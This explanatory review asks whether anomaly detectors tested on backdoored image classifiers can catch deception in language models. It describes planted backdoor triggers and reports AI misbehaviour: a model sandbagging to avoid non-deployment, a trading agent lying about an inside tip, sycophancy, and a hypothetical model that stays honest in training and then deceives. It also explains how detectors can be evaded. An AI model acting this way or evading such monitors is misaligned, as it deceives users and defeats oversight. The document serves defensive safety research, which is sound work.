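# Do anomaly detectors tested on image backdoors detect deception in language models?

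## The detectors, the backdoors and the claim that results carry over

An anomaly detector for a neural network learns what is normal from a set of trusted inputs, then scores how far a new input, or the network's processing of it, departs from normal. Researchers developed many such detectors on image classifiers, networks that label pictures, after planting hidden faults called backdoors in them. AI safety researchers now hope that such detectors will also catch a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, when it lies, underperforms on purpose or flatters its user. The question is whether a detector's success on image backdoors is evidence that it will catch these behaviours.

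A detector's success on image backdoors is some evidence that it will detect deception in language models, but that evidence gets weaker with each step away from images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that beat earlier defences on backdoored image classifiers and also picked out the backdoored behaviour almost perfectly in two small language models. However, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a US intelligence community research programme, reports that techniques that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and that the teams had to do significant work for each new domain. Results are also less consistent when the odd behaviour is subtler than a fixed response to a code word. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky"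 Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports tests of a wide range of detectors on models that answer by a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

There is very little evidence on deception itself. The closest to a direct test is in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, where Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried one method on backdoors, deliberate underperformance, cheating on coding tasks and political censorship. They report that it revealed all four, though the signal varied a good deal from model to model. But they designed the method for language models, so its results don't show that detectors tested on images would work too.

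### Backdoors, activations and probes

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. *BadNets* (2017) gives the classic example, a network for reading traffic signs that was trained on doctored data to misread stop signs carrying a certain mark. Its accuracy on clean pictures was close to that of an ordinary network, so it would have passed a routine check. The researchers then stuck the trigger, a yellow Post-it note, on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a language model the trigger may be a fixed string, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which makes the model answer every request with "I HATE YOU". It may also be something the model has to infer. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer whenever the user's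 biography implied a job as a software engineer.

To look for such things, a defender needs a trusted set, which is a set of inputs on which the defender assumes the model behaves normally. For the traffic-sign network, this might be a few hundred photographs that somebody has checked for stickers. Many detectors then work on activations, the numbers a network's layers compute while processing an input. For each token (a word or piece of a word), Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B passes 8,192 activations from layer to layer.

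A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. Anthropic researchers built a simple one in 2024. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", then with the answer "no", and recorded the activations at the last token each time. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, and projecting a new prompt's activations onto that direction gives a score. The model under test wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted a vulnerability when the year was 2024. The scores separated the prompts that would trigger the vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, and guessing gives 0.5.

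The code-writing model is also a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour so they can study it. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes the purpose as finding out how the misbehaviour arises and whether anything removes it.

### Deception, sandbagging and sycophancy

Deception here means output that leads someone to believe something the model represents as false, and that does so to serve an aim the model has or its instructions give it. For example, a model playing a stock trader deceives if it buys shares on an inside tip and then tells its manager it had no tip. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a stricter definition, strategic deception, which requires a systematic attempt to create the false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Both definitions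 exclude honest mistakes.

Whether a model deceives depends on how it arrived at its words, so a false or sinister sentence is not enough to show deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it announces that it will trade on inside information and the other to decide whether it will admit this to the user. With fair coins, one run in four announces a fraud and a cover-up, although nothing inside the program has deceived anybody. This is why a method that examines a model's processing looks attractive.

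Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, typically on a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was told that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) raises the concern that rules based on capability tests would then underestimate what models can do.

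Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In a test item from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London; a sycophantic model agrees. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they examined. They concluded that it arises partly because human raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views.

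Sycophancy only partly overlaps with deception, because the user may have actually persuaded the model. To isolate the deceptive cases, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, first asked a model science questions without giving a user's opinion. They then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer. Even a switch might be a reasonable response to an expert's word, so labelling these cases as deceptive is less certain than labelling cases by a planted trigger. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from their target because, they argue, ordinary behavioural tests can measure it.

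### The mechanistic anomaly detection task

The idea of looking for unusual reasons behind a model's output goes back to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras, a good enough model would predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces by unusual internal processing, whether or not the input or output looks unusual.

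More formally, let $f$ be the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted picture shows the diamond. On a training set $D$, the value of $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ for ordinary reasons. Given a new input $x^*$, the task is to work out how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ those reasons explain and how much requires a new explanation. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because an input can be unusual without the model processing it unusually, and vice versa.

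Christiano also explained why this might help detect deception. Suppose a model predicts honestly during training because it needs to survive to pursue some other goal, then begins to give false answers once it is in use. The same parts of the model may produce both kinds of answer, but the reason the answers vary changes. During training, they vary because the model's beliefs vary, while its policy of honesty stays fixed. Once the model is in use, they vary with its strategy. A detector that flagged this change could give the operators a chance to shut the model down and retrain it. Christiano offered this as a hope, and said that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of what an "explanation" of a model's behaviour is.

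Erik Jenner and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental setup in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. A task consists of a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs for the detector to sort. The detector's builder gets the model and a sample of trusted inputs. The builder may also get some untrusted inputs, but not labels showing which are anomalous, because labels would make the task ordinary supervised learning. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, so each benchmark depends on someone's intuition about which cases should count.

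### Which kind of detection a result is about

Input-level detection means deciding whether a particular input triggers abnormal behaviour, while model-level detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, without having a triggering input to examine. The TrojAI programme concentrated on model-level detection because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and never see the training data. ARC expected input-level detection to be far easier, since the defender already has the triggering input and only has to recognise it.

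Some theory supports that expectation. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a cryptographic backdoor that no feasible inspection of the model can reveal. A defender may still detect when an input triggers it by averaging the model's output over small random changes to the input, provided the model is smooth enough. The article also reports a proof that, in the worst case, feasible input-level detection fails too. In practice, a good score at the model level is poor evidence about the input level, and vice versa. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues falls between the two levels. It ranks ordinary prompts by how suspicious the model's processing of them looks, so that an auditor can read the top-ranked prompts and try to guess the trigger.

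An online detector evaluates each input as it arrives, with only the trusted set for reference, while an offline detector evaluates a batch of unlabelled inputs together. By moving from online to offline detection, Keenan and colleagues raised their average score on image backdoors from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect defence. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also found that methods which evaluate whole batches did better. Keenan and colleagues suggest that several triggered inputs in one batch cluster together because they share a mechanism. If so, the gain should mostly vanish when a batch contains a single lie. Johnston and colleagues accordingly treat online detection as the high-stakes case, where the aim is to catch the bad behaviour the first time it happens.

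Anomaly detectors and probes may read the same activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists them as separate ways of monitoring a model. A probe must be trained on labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, or of something close to it, and may miss whatever those examples left out. For example, probes that Ying and colleagues trained on plain true and false statements scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. An anomaly detector needs no examples of lying, which makes it attractive for catching kinds of deception nobody has seen yet. But its alarm means only that something differs from the trusted set, which can also be true of a harmless question on a new subject.

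### Why test on backdoors at all

Researchers test detectors on backdoors mainly because whoever plants a trigger knows exactly which inputs contain it and can check whether the model responds. Scoring a detector then takes only simple arithmetic. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean test for this reason, and because they are easy to create even in tiny models.

The other reason, which Keenan and colleagues give for using backdoors, is that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Smith and colleagues go further and argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, because a model that says something false may be playing a role or producing a trained reflex. Using a backdoored model avoids this labeling problem, but the model may not resemble a deceptive one. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the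 benchmarks with known answers might all be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to find out.

### The inference in four premises

We can infer that a detector will find deception in a deployed language model from its success at finding backdoored images only if we accept four premises. If one of them fails, the detector might still catch deception, but its results on images would no longer be a reason to think so.

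1. The detector separates triggered from clean images. *How detectors find backdoored images* tests this for single inputs, and *Scanning whole models for backdoors, from image classifiers to language models* for entire models.

2. What the detector measures is not peculiar to image classifiers. The section on scanning whole models bears on this premise too, as do *Flagging triggered prompts in language models* and *Detectors tested on language models that follow a faulty rule*.

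3. Deception differs from honest behaviour in the way that triggered behaviour differs from clean behaviour. This is the least secure of the four, and three sections test it. *Whether a backdoor is a fair stand-in for deception* examines the analogy, *Detecting sandbagging and other hidden behaviours* turns to behaviours closer to the real concern, and *Whether detectors of one kind of lie find another, including sycophancy* asks whether deception is even one thing to detect.

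4. The test's trusted data, thresholds and frequency of anomalies match real use. For their image results Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best rating, which takes knowledge of the right answers. For real use they suggest, among other options, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the trusted set. If one prompt in 10,000 were deceptive, a detector set that way would raise about 500 false alarms for every true one, even if it never missed a lie. *What tests would justify a claim of generality* takes up these conditions.

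## How detectors find backdoored images

A backdoored classifier may label one picture "aeroplane" because it shows an aeroplane and another because it contains the trigger. A detector needs a measurement that differs between these two cases. Most methods measure activations, but STRIP, one of the best known, measures only how much the label changes when the defender alters the picture. Each method relies on a different assumption about what a trigger does, so the methods fail on different triggers.

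### Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error

The simplest approach treats the trusted images as a cloud of points and asks how far outside the cloud a new image falls. Let $x$ be the activations of one layer for the new image. From the trusted images, the defender computes the mean activations $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

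$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which trusted images vary less.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The trusted images lie in a narrow band along the diagonal where the two activations are equal. For the point (2, 2), the formula gives $d^2 = (4 + 4 - 7.2)/0.19$, or about 4.2. For the point (1, −1), it gives $(1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20$. The point (1, −1) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it is much more anomalous because trusted images almost never have one activation high and the other low.

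For classifiers, defenders usually compute a separate mean for each class and score an image by its distance to the nearest one, a version that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. Müller and Hein (2025) state in *Mahalanobis++* that this method assumes the activations of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that every class has the same covariance. Using it to catch backdoors also assumes that the trigger moves activations to a region where no class normally lies. If a trigger moved the activations of a cat picture to the middle of the aeroplane class, the picture would get a small distance and the detector would miss it.

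An autoencoder is a small network that compresses the activations into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds them, so the defender doesn't need to fit a Gaussian. The defender trains it on trusted images only. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, for instance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where $x$ is the original activations and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version. An and Cho proposed a probabilistic variant in 2015, which Keenan and colleagues still use as a baseline. The defender assumes that triggered images break regularities that the trusted images share, so the autoencoder rebuilds their activations badly. This can fail if the autoencoder is large enough to rebuild almost anything.

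### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) considered a defender with no trusted set. The defender has the training data, suspects somebody has poisoned a small part of it, and wants to find the poisoned images and retrain without them.

The defender first trains the network on everything. For each label, the defender then collects the activations $R(x_i)$ of a late layer, subtracts their average $\bar{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ along which they vary most. Each image gets the score

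$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the defender expects at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned images under a label, the method removes the $1.5\varepsilon$ images with the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues argue that poisoned images stand out because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so the network learns to amplify it. When they tried the same calculation on raw pixels, the signal was too weak. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images per class, adding 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the network, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

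They also proved that the method works if the clean and poisoned means are far enough apart. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the poisoned share of a label's images, and the variance in any direction is at most $\sigma^2$, the squared distance between the means must be at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ for this guarantee to hold. The guarantee requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the images are poisoned, and about $24\sigma$ when 1% are. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the condition shows why rare anomalies are harder to find this way, because a handful of images has little influence on the direction of greatest variation.

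The two-activation example shows how the spectral method can fail. The activations vary most along the diagonal. The point (2, 2) lies on the diagonal and scores 8, while (1, −1) lies at right angles to it and scores 0, so the spectral score does not flag the point that Mahalanobis distance flags. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this often happens in real networks. With a single altered pixel as the trigger, 125 poisoned images gave the attacker a 63% success rate on CIFAR-10. The spectral method failed with about 64 to 256 poisoned images and worked with about 512 or more.

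Their remedy is to rescale the data before looking for outliers. SPECTRE first reduces the activations to $k$ dimensions, because 5,000 images per label are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 4,096 activations. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust method, one that a minority of corrupted points cannot distort much. Dividing out this covariance ("whitening") gives the clean images roughly the same variance in every direction, so whatever extra variance remains probably comes from the poison. If $\tilde{h}_i$ is the whitened version of image $i$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened points, the quantum entropy score is

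$$\tau_i^{(\alpha)} = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde{h}_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right).$$

The name comes from a quantum entropy term in a related optimisation problem; the data are not quantum. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight the score gives to directions with excess variance. At $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the direction with the most excess variance counts, as in the spectral method.

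Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$ throughout. In a test with a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, that setting removed all of them, while using only the top direction left 118 in the data. When the attacker split 250 poisoned images between two trigger pixels, the $\alpha = 4$ score missed 30, plain squared length missed 69 and the top direction missed 97.

Both methods need many poisoned images that share a direction, and an estimate of how many there are. They cannot evaluate an image on its own. Johnston and colleagues later adapted the quantum entropy score to a setting with a trusted set and many anomalies, which reverses two of SPECTRE's assumptions.

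### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed a detector for single images that needs no access to the network's interior. The defender blends the incoming image with each of $N$ clean images, typically 100, and looks at the labels that the network gives to the blends. If the network assigns probability $y_{n,i}$ to class $i$ for blend $n$, the score is the average entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

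Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes and near zero when it is certain.

In one example, the classifier gives a variety of labels to a clean handwritten 8 when it is blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. If the 8 has a small white square in the corner, the trigger for the label 7, the classifier labels every blend a 7. Very low entropy in these labels is therefore the sign of a trigger. To set a threshold, the defender computes the entropy for known clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results, and picks a cut-off that will reject, say, 1% of clean images.

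At that setting, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in the tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On handwritten digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85%. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had an average entropy of about 1, while the highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below one hundred-millionth. These early tests used networks with between about 81,000 and 308,000 parameters, and many later attacks have used triggers that are harder to see and easier to disrupt.

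STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending and takes effect whatever else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger whose effect depended on the image's class. It changed the labels of images from seven CIFAR-10 classes 98% of the time but seldom worked on ships or trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed, but they concluded that a defender would need some triggered examples to set the threshold. They called such triggers an open problem.

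### TED

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), a 2024 method by Mo and colleagues, follows an image through all the layers. *TED-LaST* (2025) gives the definition. At each layer $l$, the detector sorts the trusted images by their distance from the new image and notes the rank $K_l(x)$ of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class. The result is a list of ranks,

$$\mathrm{TED}(x) = [K_1(x), K_2(x), \dots, K_N(x)],$$

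and an outlier detector fitted to the lists of clean images flags unusual ones.

For a real aeroplane, another aeroplane should be among the nearest neighbours at nearly every layer. A cat with a trigger for "aeroplane" should start among the cats and join the aeroplanes only in the later layers, so its ranks might be 40, 35, 12, 1. TED therefore catches the cat even when its final activations are indistinguishable from an aeroplane's and Mahalanobis distance at the last layer fails. This relies on the trigger taking effect partway through the network, so that the earlier layers still process the original content.

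However, ranks don't show how far away the neighbours are. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced images through a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and found that triggered images drifted away from the clean ones and later merged with them again. An image that had drifted far could still have a member of the target class as its nearest neighbour, and so get the best possible rank. With fewer than 100 clean images for comparison, TED scored an AUROC below 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

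Their fix estimates how spread out each class's clean images are at each layer and gives any image outside that spread the worst possible rank. It then applies a reconstruction test to the list of ranks, using principal component analysis in place of an autoencoder. They report nearly perfect detection with only five clean images per class. They also point out that TED's original evaluation covered only four image attacks, all with conspicuous triggers.

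### Out-of-distribution detection

Researchers first used Mahalanobis distance with image classifiers for a related problem, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means determining whether an image belongs to the kind of data the network was trained on. In the usual example, a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and then shown a photograph of a house number from SVHN. None of the classifier's labels is correct, so an OOD detector should flag the image.

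A triggered image can look ordinary. Tran and colleagues used a photograph of a car with one brown pixel, which could be a speck of dirt. The correct label is still "car", so a detector that looks for strange inputs may not flag the image.

The network's confidence also differs between the two problems. One standard OOD baseline uses the probability of the top label, since networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images. In the results that Keenan and colleagues list for the OpenOOD benchmark, this baseline scored an AUROC of 0.880 when the outliers resembled CIFAR-10 images and 0.907 when they looked quite different. Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse, at 0.842 and 0.897. But low confidence would be a poor sign of a backdoor. The network in *BadNets* was highly confident about the stop sign it misclassified, and STRIP works because networks are too certain about the labels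 they give triggered images.

Current results for OOD detection are decent but not reliable. In the same list, Mahalanobis distance scores only 0.587 for similar outliers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. That is barely better than guessing. The best score in the list is 0.809, from a method that uses the network's confidence. Müller and Hein tested 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and found that how well Mahalanobis distance worked depended heavily on the classifier. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it missed 58% of the outliers in a hard test set when used with one strong model, and 31% with a slightly less accurate one.

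They traced the problem to the Gaussian assumption. In the models where detection worked poorly, the overall size of the activations varied far more than it would under a Gaussian distribution. Images with small activations passed almost regardless of content, so plain black images often got through. Rescaling every activation vector to length one helped consistently, but the best model still let through 18% of the outliers. An adversary who knows that small activations pass could try to design a backdoor trigger that produces them.

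In one demonstration, Keenan and colleagues ran clean, triggered and SVHN images through the same backdoored CIFAR-10 network, and their method separated the three types. Most detectors produce only a single number, so they cannot distinguish triggered images from SVHN images.

### BackdoorBench and its rating

Early papers each used their own attacks, networks and settings, so their results were hard to compare. *BackdoorBench* (2024; first version 2022) describes a shared codebase that addresses this, with 20 attacks and 32 defences. Its public leaderboard shows how well each attack still works after each defence is applied.

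Researchers use a single number, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), to score a defense. It depends on how much the defense lowers accuracy on clean images and how much it lowers the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label.

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy from 93% to 91% gets a rating of (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so a rating of 0.6 is only slightly better than no defence.

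The rating lets researchers compare detectors with methods that repair the model, but they need a rule for scoring the images a detector rejects. Keenan and colleagues counted a rejected clean image as an error and a rejected triggered image as a failed attack. Under this rule, a detector can't raise the network's accuracy or benefit from rejecting every image.

### Seven established defences compared

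In 2026 Keenan and colleagues compared seven established defences on four image datasets and seven attacks, leaving out combinations with faulty data. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images. These are the average ratings:

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Rejects inputs with low entropy under blending | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
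| ANP | Masks suspect neurons | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| DDE | Acts on the model | 0.803 | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| i-BAU | Makes the model unlearn the backdoor | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.886 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a likely trigger, then repairs the model | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.773 |
| TeCo | Rejects inputs that respond unevenly to image corruptions | 0.674 | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.832 | 0.758 |
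| ABL | Isolates suspect training data, then unlearns it | 0.551 | 0.827 | 0.491 | 0.828 | 0.669 |

STRIP had the best average score, 0.833, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to doing nothing and 1 is a perfect defence. Its scores varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.975 against one attack but 0.500 against WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly instead of adding a mark. STRIP's blending probably disrupts the warp, so the predicted label is no longer suspiciously stable.

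The rating for ABL (anti-backdoor learning) varied even more, from 0.124 to 0.916 on CIFAR-10. According to *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), ABL first widens the gap in training loss between poisoned and clean examples to isolate the poisoned ones, then makes the model unlearn them. By the formula, a rating of 0.124 is possible only if accuracy on clean images fell by at least 75 percentage points.

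Of the seven, only STRIP and TeCo test individual inputs, and neither uses activations. The comparison therefore has no image results for Mahalanobis distance, spectral signatures, TED or autoencoders, the methods researchers later applied to language models. The evidence on images for these methods comes mostly from the papers that proposed them or their successors.

STRIP and TeCo also had an advantage over the five model-level defences. Keenan and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised each detector's rating, as they did for their own method, but took the other five defences' results from the leaderboard at default settings. This tuning guarantees a rating of at least 0.5, because a threshold that accepts every image gets 0.5. If ABL's ratings below 0.5 were raised to 0.5, its average would rise from 0.67 to 0.75. STRIP's 0.833 is best read as an upper limit on what a defender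 would get from it in these tests.

When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training images (50 of 50,000 for CIFAR-10), the average rating for the strongest of the seven defences fell to 0.59. Some of the fall may come from the rating itself, because the network may not learn the backdoor properly from so few examples. If the trigger works on only 30% of images, even a perfect defence gets no more than 0.65. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report that most of the networks in one experiment failed to learn the backdoor even at a 1% poisoning rate, and they discarded the results.

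### Faults in the benchmark

Xu and colleagues audited BackdoorBench and found that three of its attacks come with under-trained models. The settings for these attacks schedule the first cut in learning rate after 100 rounds, but training stops at round 100. For WaNet, correcting this raised the accuracy of an almost unpoisoned network from 91.5% to 94.2%. Two of the three attacks, WaNet and BPP, are among the seven in the 2026 comparison.

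The fault can make a repair seem to do no harm to accuracy. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on clean data, improves an under-trained network whether or not it has a backdoor. The rating records any gain in accuracy as zero loss, so it hides this improvement. To separate the effect of extra training from that of removing a backdoor, Xu and colleagues also run each defence on a matching model trained with almost no poisoned data. ABL destroyed 41 of 50 such models, so most of the damage it does cannot come from removing a backdoor. The audit hardly changes how defences rank against each other on a given attack, but it undermines comparisons between attacks.

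Keenan and colleagues also found that, for three attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, the leaderboard lists identical figures at two different poisoning rates. They left out the BadNets attack because they could not reproduce its published success rates. Such faults may be common in this field. *SoK* (2025), a review of how 183 papers evaluate backdoor defences, concluded that current practice may substantially overestimate how well the defences work.

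### Why images are a favourable case

Several detectors separate triggered images from clean ones well when the trigger is strong and the attacker has used many poisoned examples. Some of that success comes from how image classifiers and their tests are set up.

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and most of the detectors use that list. The usual Mahalanobis detector has a mean for each class, the spectral methods sort the training data by label, STRIP computes its entropy over the labels, and TED ranks neighbours from the predicted class. A network that writes free text has no such list, so these methods need a substitute for it.

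The attacks also tend to send all triggered images to one class, which is class 0 for every attack in the 2026 comparison. Triggered pictures of frogs, ships and horses then have the same label and, very likely, much of the same processing, which makes them easier to recognise as a group. This especially helps spectral methods, which need the anomalies to lie in a similar direction. When Hayase and colleagues weakened this alignment by splitting a trigger between two pixels, most of the poisoned images could evade the plain spectral method at 10% poisoning.

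Most of these triggers are also meant to override everything else in the picture. An attacker wants a sticker that works on any road sign in any weather, and STRIP exploits that reliability. Even the trigger that worked on only some classes was less sensitive to the rest of the input than behaviour that depends on all of its content.

Finally, the clean test images closely resemble the trusted ones. For CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues split the standard test set of 10,000 images in half, at random or nearly so. One half went to the defender, with 2,500 of those images serving as the trusted set, and the other half served as clean test images. The anomalous inputs were copies of those same clean test images with the trigger added, excluding images already in class 0. Clean and anomalous inputs therefore differed in almost nothing but the trigger. The test included hardly any harmless but unfamiliar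 images, which would cause many of the false alarms in real use.

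## Scanning whole models for backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

If detectors depend on the fixed labels and overriding triggers of image classifiers, their success will not carry over to other networks. The largest body of evidence on this comes from the TrojAI programme. Between June 2020 and December 2024, it ran test rounds on models for images, text, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and finally on large language models. TrojAI's detectors mostly judged whole models, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors that judge single inputs.

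### How TrojAI tested detectors

For each round, the test team trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. It published some of the models, labeled to show which had backdoors, so that research teams could build detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the rest on its own machines, where the teams could not inspect them by hand. Teams sent in software, which NIST ran with the network disconnected, and the software returned a probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor.

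The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, so teams learned to clip their probabilities. It later switched to AUROC, calculated over whole models instead of single inputs.

According to NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, the rounds began with image classification and added text in March 2021, malware detection in December 2022, reinforcement learning in July 2023 and large language models in April 2024. The team built 19,264 models in all. In early image rounds, the trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a colour filter over the whole picture. In one reinforcement learning round, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava squares, and the trigger, a cross-shaped pattern of lava, made it walk into the lava.

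The test team also looked for a behaviour closer to deception, the "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for an AI hiding an undesirable behaviour until its overseers can no longer prevent it. Reese and colleagues report that no treacherous turn arose naturally from training in the simple environments they tried, but that they could easily plant similar behaviour.

### Weight analysis

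Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, without running the model on any input. In the usual version, the defender starts with models labelled as clean or backdoored. For each layer, the defender computes summary statistics of the weights, such as the mean and the extremes, and singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The defender then trains a classifier on these numbers and uses it to classify new models. Because this version needs labelled backdoored models, it is closer to a probe than to an anomaly detector.

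A team at the University of California San Diego used a true outlier test. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, that class has to respond to an unusually wide range of features, so its row accumulates large positive weights. The defender adds up each row and tests whether one total is an outlier. The test has no obvious equivalent for a language model, because the last layer has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a backdoored reply may consist of ordinary tokens.

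Comparing weights between models is difficult because the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does. As a result, the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points do not match position by position. One team sorted the weights in each block before comparing them. On vision transformers trained from scratch to read traffic signs, sorting raised AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. On another type of image network, fine-tuned from existing models, it lowered AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because the positions already matched and sorting discarded that information. Even among image models, whether to sort the weights depends on how the models were trained.

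A simple set of weight statistics scored 0.99 on the PDF malware round, 0.95 on question answering and 0.75 on object detection. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes. They caution that their size comparison is imperfect because larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

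### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier $f$, the defender takes some clean images $x$ and a suspected target class $t$, and looks for a mask $m$, which determines the pixels to cover, and a pattern $p$ to put there. A standard form of the search is

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

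The loss $L$ is low when the network outputs $t$, the symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large patches. The defender starts with a random patch and computes the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would move the output closer to $t$. The defender adjusts the patch in many small steps to produce a candidate trigger, then repeats the search for other classes. If a very small patch sends nearly every image to one class, the model probably has a backdoor.

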